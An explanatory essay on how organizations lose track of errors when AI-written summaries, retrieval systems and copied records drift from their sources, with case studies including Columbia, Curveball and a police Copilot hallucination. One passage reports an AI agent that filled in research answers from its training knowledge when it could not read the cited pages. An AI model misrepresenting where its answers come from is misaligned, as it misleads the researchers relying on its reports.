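# How organizations lose the ability to notice when their AI-mediated knowledge drifts

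## What it means for an organization's knowledge to drift unnoticed

Companies, public agencies and research groups depend on written records such as minutes, test results, policies and transcripts. Most people rarely open the originals. They read a summary or a wiki page, or ask an AI system, and more and more of what they read is AI-written text about other text. That text can drift from the originals without anyone noticing, and the organization then acts on claims its own evidence doesn't support.

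The essay *When AI summaries become your sources* gives an invented example in which a software team records a decision about a new data importer. The team may switch it on for internal accounts once its retry tests pass, but customer rollout remains unapproved. A later summary records only that the team approved the new importer. Whoever prepares the launch works from that summary and writes a launch note stating that customer rollout is approved.

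The launch note is false, although nobody lied. The summary isn't plainly false, because the team did approve the importer for some accounts and on one condition.

The decision note in this story is a *source record*, meaning the document, data or observation that a claim ultimately rests on. The summary and the launch note are *derived records*, which are texts made from other records. A claim's *provenance* is the recorded chain from the claim back to its source record. The launch note's chain runs through the summary to a decision that contradicts the launch note. *Knowledge drift* is a growing gap between the content of an organization's working records and what its source records, or the world, support.

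Which record counts as the source depends on the claim. The decision note is enough to confirm what the team decided, but somebody has to find the test result to confirm whether the retry tests passed afterwards.

A language model, an AI system that generates text after learning patterns from a large body of text, can write the summary and answer questions. But if the model never saw the decision note in training, it has no information about the importer. Companies therefore often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model searches a set of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. LinkedIn's customer-support system works this way because, as *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) explains, support knowledge is proprietary and changes constantly. The system splits help articles and product documentation into passages, retires old content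 at each refresh, and attaches a source and web address to every passage it retrieves.

RAG helps only if the documents are sound. If someone adds the launch note to the index, the assistant may tell the next person who asks about the importer that customers can have it, and cite the note. The citation correctly shows where the assistant found the statement, but doesn't show that anyone approved the release. If a colleague then writes an FAQ page from the note, two documents will report an approval that nobody gave.

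Knowledge drift differs from model collapse, in which models lose information through repeated training on the output of earlier models. Rewriting a project note doesn't retrain a model. Drift can also happen without AI, since people have always passed on conclusions without the evidence behind them, which organization theorists call uncertainty absorption.

### Wrong records, old records, and errors nobody can find

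A record can be inaccurate from the day someone writes it, as the launch note was, or become inaccurate later. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a document store holds the sentence "the service runs on port 8000" and the same sentence with port 8080, added after a migration. RAG systems commonly convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Both sentences match a question about the port equally well, so ranking by similarity doesn't favor the current one.

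A system that compares each new sentence with the stored ones, so that it can replace any the new one contradicts, cannot use a similarity threshold to tell updates from duplicates. In the paper's measurements, contradictions are on average closer to the original sentence than rewordings are, because changing one number is a smaller edit than rephrasing. Sometimes the search finds only the superseded document, and the system then reports outdated information as fact, as *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of AI search over company documents, points out.

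Faults like these are ordinary. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 of them (3.3%) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. This rate is a lower bound, since their search could miss contradictions. Wikipedia is still worth using, partly because its editors keep finding and fixing errors.

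The subject here is organizations that can no longer find their errors, whether their records were wrong from the start or became outdated later. This is a different problem from having errors. Such an organization may have few errors today, but it has no way of learning when that changes.

Gerlach and Lange (2026), in *Fading Memories*, describe one way this can happen when companies use machine-learning systems to make predictions from historical data, for instance in factory quality control. Employees who rely on the system use their own expertise less, and they forget it or leave, while new hires learn less of it. Meanwhile, conditions change, so the historical data no longer matches them and the predictions get worse. Repairing the system takes people who can recognize a bad prediction, and the company now has fewer of them. In the University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* (2026),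 a press release on the study, Gerlach warns that the decline can be "creeping and unnoticed". The study builds a theory from earlier findings and offers no new data, so it makes this process plausible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

Engineers who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps and keep notes as they go, describe a similar problem called memory drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the gradual deviation of an agent's stored knowledge from ground truth, and names repeated summarization as a main cause. The paper proposes measuring drift, $\delta$, as the divergence between the embedding of the agent's memory at time $T$, $E(M_T)$, and the embedding of a reference ledger of true facts, $E(\mathcal{K}_{\text{true}})$. The port example suggests a weakness in this measure, since changing one digit barely moves an embedding.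 The larger difficulty for an organization is keeping such a ledger, because once it throws away the source records, it has nothing to measure drift against.

### The steps of error correction

Error correction starts when someone compares a claim with its source, notices that the two don't match, and reports the mismatch. Someone then traces the error to its origin and repairs it everywhere people or software have copied it.

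An error is corrected only if comparison, noticing, reporting and complete repair all succeed, so the whole process is less reliable than any single step. If each step independently succeeds nine times in ten, the process corrects $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ of errors, and about a third survive. If one step never happens, every error survives, however good the other steps are.

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at large public events, advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa, as West Midlands Police had recommended. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the force gave it a written report. The report cited a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke,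 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, reports an explanation from someone in the force that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and was "an AI hallucination".

Comparison with the source was already difficult for other parts of the report. Much of the report concerned disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, which the force had discussed with Dutch police in an unrecorded video meeting. The officer who attended took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and then disposed of them, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. In other places a comparison was possible and would have revealed a discrepancy. The report gave the number of officers deployed in the Netherlands as 5,000, while the force's own records of what the Dutch had told it put the number at about 2,000. The Dutch police told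 Cooke's inspectors that the true figure was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

The force also failed to notice the errors. Some of the material never went through its intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Senior officers then repeated false claims to the advisory group and to members of parliament. The MPs' report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), concludes that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence".

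In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates police misconduct, announced that it was examining a staff member's conduct. The allegation, then unproven, was that this person took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.

Tracing the error took months. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the force first blamed "social media scraping" or faulty online searches, and that its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI." Days later he wrote to them that Copilot had produced the West Ham match. In the letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, he said he and an assistant chief constable had until then believed it came from Google. The report's contents had already spread by then, because the force had drawn its key media messages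 from it, as one officer told Cooke's inspectors. Outsiders did much of the checking. A newspaper spoke to the Dutch police, and then inspectors gathered about 200 documents and held 20 interviews.

Not all of this was due to AI. Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in the report and attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot, though the Home Affairs Committee cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Cooke and the committee both attribute the slant of the force's assessment to confirmation bias. The advisory group had also first given its advice on 16 October, before the written report existed. Copilot supplied at least one error, but the way the force kept and checked its records had more to do with how long that error went uncorrected.

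The last step, repairing every copy, is awkward even for people who are trying. Some knowledge bases link related entries explicitly, so software can follow the links to find what else a correction affects. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) observes that in a store of long documents cut into loose passages, a correction often "has no obvious place to land". Someone who fixes the importer's launch note may never learn that the FAQ page exists.

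Sometimes a team notices the drift, traces it, and corrects it. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes researchers who kept a shared wiki with AI agents while testing whether one set of questions would suit the websites of many different manufacturers. During a routine check, a researcher found an answer whose stated source began "Prior knowledge of" the company. The agent had been filling in answers from its training whenever it couldn't read the web page, which put earlier results in doubt too. Because the wiki held a detailed summary of every run, the researcher could search the old answers for similar phrases without repeating the experiments. The main finding held up, and the team kept the original claims beside the corrections, where later readers can see what changed.

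### "Knowledge decay"

In a June 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College warn of a related problem, "knowledge decay". The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) describes it as a process that builds up over months. Someone hands in AI-made work that reads well but is wrong or has little in it. The people who have to use it lose time checking and redoing it, the errors compound from one department to the next, and the company's collective knowledge gets worse. A passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Your AI Strategy May Be Training Employees to Stop Thinking* emphasizes that this happens "at scale and in sequence across a business's processes". Holweg and Davenport don't oppose all uses of AI, and Tangermann's *Companies That Embraced AI Are Now Rotting Away* quotes their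 view that proprietary models or data "may well add value".

As The Next Web notes, the article draws together existing findings and presents no new data, and nobody has tested the idea in a controlled study. The most concrete numbers in the discussion come from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Of those surveyed, 41% had received "workslop", AI-made work without the substance to advance a task, in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to sort out.

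Apart from the usual doubts about self-reported time, these numbers are weak evidence of *unnoticed* drift because workers can report only the time they spent on bad work they recognized. The loss of trust that Holweg and Davenport describe has a similar limitation as evidence. It does damage, but staff who distrust the company wiki have at least noticed something wrong, whereas the importer team has not if everyone there believes the launch note. A company could have both problems, but evidence of knowledge decay is still weak evidence that errors are going unseen.

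### The case that AI makes errors easier to find

AI might well improve how organizations use their knowledge. In their opinion piece *Why your company keeps forgetting what it knows*, Brekke and Yu (2026) argue that companies store plenty of information but fail to use it when they need it, and that generative AI can connect the archive to live decisions. For example, someone who asks an assistant what the team decided about customer rollout may get the original note, which nobody would have dug out by hand.

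An experiment supports this. Semnani and colleagues noticed that people are generally good at judging whether a passage contradicts a given fact but slow at finding such a passage, so they built an AI tool, CLAIRE, to find them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The group was small, however, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several contradictions. The method also depends on what is in the collection. It could catch the importer's launch note as long as the decision note is there to contradict it. Without the decision note, the summary, the launch note and the FAQ page all agree, so there is no contradiction to find.

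In mathematics, AI has helped correct an out-of-date record using published sources that people had overlooked. A public website lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved, but the solutions are scattered across decades of literature, and mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that had already been solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) later counted 77 Erdős problems for which a community wiki records an AI-assisted literature search.

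*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) lists 47 outdated statements that the maintainer of one software project had corrected in its documentation. A monthly AI audit had found 22 of them. The paper warns that a list built partly from an AI's finds will over-represent errors that the AI can detect.

The claim that AI makes an organization's knowledge drift unnoticed is a hypothesis to test, and the result may differ between two departments that use the same software. The relevant measure is the *detection rate*, the share of existing errors that an organization finds in a given period. An assistant should raise this rate if it leads people back to the decision note, but it could lower the rate if it lets them skip the note entirely.

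## How organizations lost sight of their evidence before AI

Since the 1950s, theorists have described how organizations come to act on conclusions that have become separated from the evidence behind them. Investigators have also reconstructed some cases in enough detail to compare the original evidence with what decision-makers heard.

### Uncertainty absorption

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993), first published in 1958, introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on inferences without the evidence behind them.

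Suppose a tester runs the importer's retry tests fifty times and sees two failures, both with very large files. The tester tells the team lead that the tests pass apart from an occasional problem with large files. The lead tells the launch manager that the importer is ready for internal accounts. Both summaries are reasonable, but the launch manager never hears about the problem and may be the only one who knows that the finance team uploads only large files.

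Everyone who summarizes gains influence, because the people who receive the summary have to treat it as fact. The tester decides what counts as a pass and the lead decides what counts as ready, so both shape the launch without needing formal authority over it. This influence is greatest where one person is the organization's only contact with some part of the world, because nobody else can offer a competing account.

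The launch manager can still check whether the message contradicts itself or other messages, and can consider whether this lead tends to be optimistic. Both are weak substitutes for looking at the test results, and the check for contradictions is even weaker if the other messages come from the same lead.

Every organization needs uncertainty absorption, because a director who read every test log would have no time to direct. The resulting inferences may be sound, but errors become harder to notice, because someone who has only an inference, without the evidence behind it, can't tell whether it is sound.

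### Why experience doesn't always correct the mistake

One might expect wrong inferences to come to light when things go badly. Organization theorists have described several reasons why they may not.

In 1978, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects its actions when results miss a target but doesn't question the target or the assumptions behind it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees. In double-loop learning, the organization also questions the target and assumptions, which in the thermostat example would mean asking whether 20 degrees is the right setting. A team using single-loop learning fixes each wrong launch note, while double-loop learning would lead it to ask why it writes launch notes from summaries. With single-loop learning alone, an organization notices only what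 counts as an error under its existing standard.

Barbara Levitt and James March described two further problems in 1988. The first, superstitious learning, happens when an organization draws a confident lesson from an outcome its actions didn't cause. A company might credit its new forecasting method for sales that rose because the whole market grew. Superstitious learning mainly causes errors, though continued growth will also keep the company from noticing its mistake.

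In a competency trap, an organization gets decent results from an inferior procedure and becomes more skilled at it with practice, so it never gains enough experience with a better one to discover that it is better. The organization doesn't notice its mistake because it has no results from the better procedure to compare.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed the idea of the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas wouldn't erode them. When engineers found erosion after early flights, they analyzed it, concluded that there was enough margin, and accepted it. They then judged later erosion against what they had already accepted, and the original design standard gradually mattered less. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke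 apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They had seen and recorded the erosion, but they no longer recognized it as a sign that something was wrong.

### The foam strike on Columbia

Much the same thing happened with the foam insulation on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with imagery. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

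NASA's records made the pattern harder to see. After a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, managers declined to classify the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", although they had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that part of the tank as one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the problem-reporting database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies. Deciding that a strike wasn't an anomaly therefore also kept it out of the data that might have shown a trend. No one had noticed two earlier losses from the same spot until the board had NASA review its old imagery.

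Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Tests had validated Crater for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated this piece at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that limit, although the board that investigated the accident later put it at 400 times.

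The engineers' slides included that comparison, but it was at the bottom of a page headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested to the board that a better heading would have described the models as irrelevant.

On the morning of 24 January, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support, for about 40 minutes. They stressed that they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its normal range. An hour later, McCormack summarized their work for the mission's managers in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris and said that one case was unfinished, but the transcript contains nothing about the 640-fold difference. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated the result as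 damage to repair after landing, similar to what they had seen on other flights. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis showed no threat to the flight. The managers heard this conclusion but not most of the reasons for doubting it. Even a perfect summary might not have been enough, because the briefing had concentrated on the tiles. The board's executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, attributes the loss to a breach in the leading edge of the wing, which was protected by carbon panels.

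Several people could have checked the analysis, but no manager asked for a technical paper, and nobody consulted the more experienced Crater users at Boeing's California office. Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. The military might have supplied them, but NASA never obtained any. The engineers believed they had to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without them. The error became clear on 1 February, when Columbia broke up on re-entry and its crew of seven died.

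### The warnings about Curveball

The Columbia managers lost sight of the engineers' doubts within an hour. Something similar happened in US intelligence over about three years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

American agencies believed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, mostly because of claims by an Iraqi émigré code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let Americans do so. It passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated about 100 reports of them. The source record was therefore a set of interviews that no American analyst had attended.

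The wording grew more confident as the claims moved further from these interviews. In December 2000, an intelligence report cited "credible reporting from a single source" but cautioned that analysts couldn't confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. A year later, the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment written for senior officials, stated that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the claim about mobile production to "multiple sensitive sources".

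The three other sources had supplied one report each. The DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but it didn't withdraw his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts had to remember that the warning existed, and within months they were using his information again. Calling Curveball "credible" in the estimate also misled people. The word apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

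Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories had used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites, which let them treat evidence against the laboratories as evidence of how well Iraq had hidden them. In April 2002, a second foreign service wrote that it wasn't convinced Curveball was wholly reliable. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball told him privately that Curveball might be a fabricator.

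In December 2002 an officer from this division argued at a heated CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, while an analyst defended his reporting. The assistant who had called the meeting then wrote a summary that played down the doubts. Investigators later concluded that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy. The CIA's leaders and the division chief have conflicting recollections of how much the leaders heard. The investigators found no evidence that anyone told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

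The DIA's collectors could have tried to check Curveball, but they saw themselves as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible and fitted other information. The division chief knew about the doubts but at first thought them "no big deal", because he assumed that the assessment had other sources and didn't know how much of it depended on Curveball. The senior officials who relied on the assessment didn't know how unreliable Curveball was.

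Analysts discovered the error after the invasion, when they went to Iraq and spoke to Curveball's former supervisors. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. Travel records showed he had been abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the laboratories. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agency formally withdrew his reporting that May. Repairing the damage was harder because the agencies had no system for tracking which papers had relied on which source.

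Better summaries alone might not have prevented this. The investigators mostly blamed a strong prior belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. Analysts had been wrong about Iraq's weapons programs in 1991, and that experience made them more willing to explain away signs that the programs had ended.

### A medical claim that grew through citation

Secrecy and rank help explain why nobody checked Curveball properly. Neither was an obstacle in a case from medical research, where the evidence was published in journals.

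β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibers also produce β amyloid, which injures them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped the 675 citations connecting 242 papers that discussed this claim.

The source records in this case were the experiments. Four influential papers, all from the same laboratory, reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle fibers. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data. Results in six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibers.

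Later authors mostly ignored the contrary results. Of 214 citations to these experimental papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones, although nobody had refuted the other six. Some authors also misstated the findings they cited. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Another study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three papers cited it as confirmation.

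Reviews and other papers without new data then multiplied the apparent support. If ten reviews cite one experiment and ten later papers each cite all ten reviews, a hundred chains of citation lead back to a single experiment. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while chains of supportive citation grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A single review was part of 63% of those chains.

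Any author, peer reviewer or funding panel could have looked up the contrary papers. The US National Institutes of Health released nine funded grant proposals that relied on the claim, and Greenberg found selective or distorted citation in eight. He found the pattern only because he read the literature as a whole and traced each statement back to its source.

Greenberg studied how people came to believe the claim, not whether it is true, so amyloid may still damage muscle in this disease. Deciding whether a citation supports or criticizes the claim takes some judgment, though a second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all the experimental ones. The study shows in detail how a research field can lose sight of contrary evidence, but it covers only one claim, so it can't establish how common this is.

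### Copied text in medical records

Researchers have measured how often people reuse old text in medical records. Doctors and nurses write a new note at each visit, or each day for hospital patients, and often start by copying an earlier one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced for adult patients between 2015 and 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author.

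Copied text may still be true. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) compared the copied parts of 173 intensive-care notes, written by doctors in training, with the source records, including medication logs, laboratory results, X-ray reports and signed orders. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

According to one note, the patient was not receiving quetiapine, a psychiatric drug, but the medication log showed that nurses were still giving it. In another, the words "no new imaging" had been copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that appeared in the medication log but not in the treatment plan. Another 28% were statements that the records contradicted, and 11% were statements that had gone out of date.

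These numbers don't prove that copying caused all the errors. A single reviewer checked notes from one unit and didn't check typed text for comparison. Only the out-of-date statements were more common in notes with more copied text, and that correlation was weak ($\rho = 0.22$). The error rate also depends on the definitions used. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites an earlier hospital audit that found errors in 58% of notes with copied content. Both figures are high for records that doctors use to decide on treatment.

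The doctors writing the notes could have checked them fairly easily, since they had access to the medication logs and X-ray reports. Researchers later found the errors by comparing the notes with those records. Correcting such errors is harder. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copied errors can spread through a patient's record until there are too many copies to correct, and the system gives staff no way to mark a statement as wrong.

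They also argue against blaming individual doctors or simply banning copying. Some information, such as a long-term diagnosis, stays relevant for years, and copying it into the newest note is the main way to keep it where busy colleagues will see it. Otherwise, those colleagues would have to search through many short notes. The researchers would prefer a shared document that staff can edit, with a history of the changes.

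### What AI changes

AI produces derived records faster and in greater volume. McCormack had to prepare his three-minute summary himself, and a hospital doctor has to select the text to copy. A language model can summarize every meeting in a company on the day it happens, and then summarize the summaries. Unless people also check more, they will compare a smaller share of these records with their sources.

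AI also makes derived text more fluent. When McCormack told the managers that he was "kind of just jumping to the conclusion", he warned them that there was more to hear, but a polished paragraph may contain no such warning. Rewording also makes reuse harder to detect, because the ten-word test that Steinkamp and colleagues used can't find paraphrases.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, an early hospital study, reports less copied text in emergency-department notes written with AI assistance. That may be an improvement, but the study didn't check whether the notes were accurate.

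Finally, one AI system can serve many departments. The doubts about Curveball came from officers with their own contacts abroad, and the contrary evidence about amyloid came largely from independent laboratories. If every department gets its answers from the same assistant, fewer people may have independent grounds to disagree. March explored a related danger in a 1991 simulation of organizational learning.

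Someone who reads an AI summary still receives an inference in place of the evidence, much like the launch manager who hears only that the importer is ready. A written summary can at least link to its source, which McCormack's spoken one could not. But access wasn't enough to get people to look at the contrary amyloid papers, which were in a public database, or at the medication logs, which were available to the doctors who wrote the notes.

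## What a single AI summary omits and overstates

A summary can mislead people before anyone copies or rewrites it. Suppose a language model summarizes the importer's decision note and retry test log in one paragraph for the launch manager. That paragraph can contain five kinds of error.

| Error | Source record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 48 of 50 runs passed. Both failures involved very large files. | 48 of 50 runs passed. |
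| Invention | The log contains no speed tests. | The new importer is also faster. |
| Wrong attribution | The tester recommends internal use. | The security team recommends internal use. |
| Lost condition | The team may switch the importer on for internal accounts once the retry tests pass. | The team may switch the importer on for internal accounts. |
| Raised certainty | The tester suspects that a timeout caused the failures. | A timeout caused the failures. |

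Omission and overstatement overlap. Dropping a condition is an omission, but it changes the meaning of the sentence that remains, whereas "48 of 50 runs passed" is still true.

Omissions are the hardest of these errors to see without the source. A colleague who knows that nobody tested the importer's speed may question the claim that it's faster, but an omission leaves no claim to question. Even with the source, omissions take more work to find. A reviewer can check for inventions by looking up each of the summary's claims in the source, but has to read the whole source to find what is missing and then decide whether it matters.

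A summary's faithfulness is the fraction of its claims that the source supports. Its coverage is the fraction of the claims a particular reader needs from the source that appear in the summary. The summary "48 of 50 runs passed" has a faithfulness of 1 because the log supports its only claim. But a launch manager who wants to give the importer to the finance team, which uploads only large files, needs to know both the pass rate and the kind of file that failed. For this reader, the coverage is 1/2. Another launch manager might need only the pass rate, so judging coverage requires knowing how the reader will use the summary.

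Omissions were also the most common error in the intensive-care notes that Grattan and colleagues checked. Researchers are building separate tools to detect them, such as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which starts from the source rather than the summary.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often AI summaries omit the limits on a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

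A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category of people with no number or limit ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Two experts classified every text. A third classified 100 of the texts without knowing which were AI summaries, and mostly agreed with the first two.

In one case, an abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

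Some abstracts already have broad conclusions, including 20 of the 100 medical ones, so Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the number of these abstracts from the number of summaries with broad conclusions. When simply asked to summarize, ChatGPT-4o wrote broad conclusions in 65 of its 100 summaries, an excess of 45 percentage points over the abstracts. The table gives this excess for all ten models under three kinds of request.

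| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
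| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |

The study's headline range of 26 to 73% covers the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. All three were newer models, which tended to do worse than older ones. The three Claude models, from Anthropic, didn't differ significantly from the abstracts.

Most of the errors broadened the conclusions. With the simple request, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of 2, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3. Someone who reads many such summaries will think the research supports more than it does, because there are too few errors in the other direction that could offset these.

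Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made their summaries worse on average, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect depends on the model: DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was a more reliable remedy. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

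They also compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined. The difference in the share of summaries with a broad conclusion is smaller than that. If a quarter of the human summaries had one, their odds would be 1 to 3 and the odds for the AI summaries would be 4.85 to 3, which is about 62% of them, or two and a half times as many. The odds ratio also varied widely between models. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when accessed directly and about 29 for DeepSeek.

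### Whether a broader conclusion is an error

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that both comparisons use unusually cautious writing as the standard. Abstracts in elite medical journals are short and guarded. The discussion sections of the same papers often go further in interpreting the results, and readers may want a summary to include some of that interpretation. The summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* are also a special kind of writing. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts but doesn't show which departures are exaggerations.

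This is partly right. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and some of their examples look harmless. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense alone would mislead few readers. The dulaglutide summary is harder to defend, because a doctor might need to know the dose and how long the trial lasted.

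Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge a similar limit in the human comparison. AI might compare better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than experts who write for doctors. It might also compare better with a busy employee summarizing a report for a manager, but the study didn't test that.

How much the objection matters depends on how people use the summary. A reader who has the article open can check how far a claim extends. If an organization files the summary and nobody opens the article again, its working records no longer include the dose or the 26 weeks. A summary that will replace an article should therefore follow it more closely than a summary that only introduces it.

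### Answers about the news

Peters and Chin-Yee gave each model the text to summarize. An assistant that answers a question about the news usually has to find its sources too, so it can go wrong in more ways. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested such answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

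In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, added slant and context.

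They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes answers with no sources and claims that the cited source doesn't support. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of the answers, and context in 14%.

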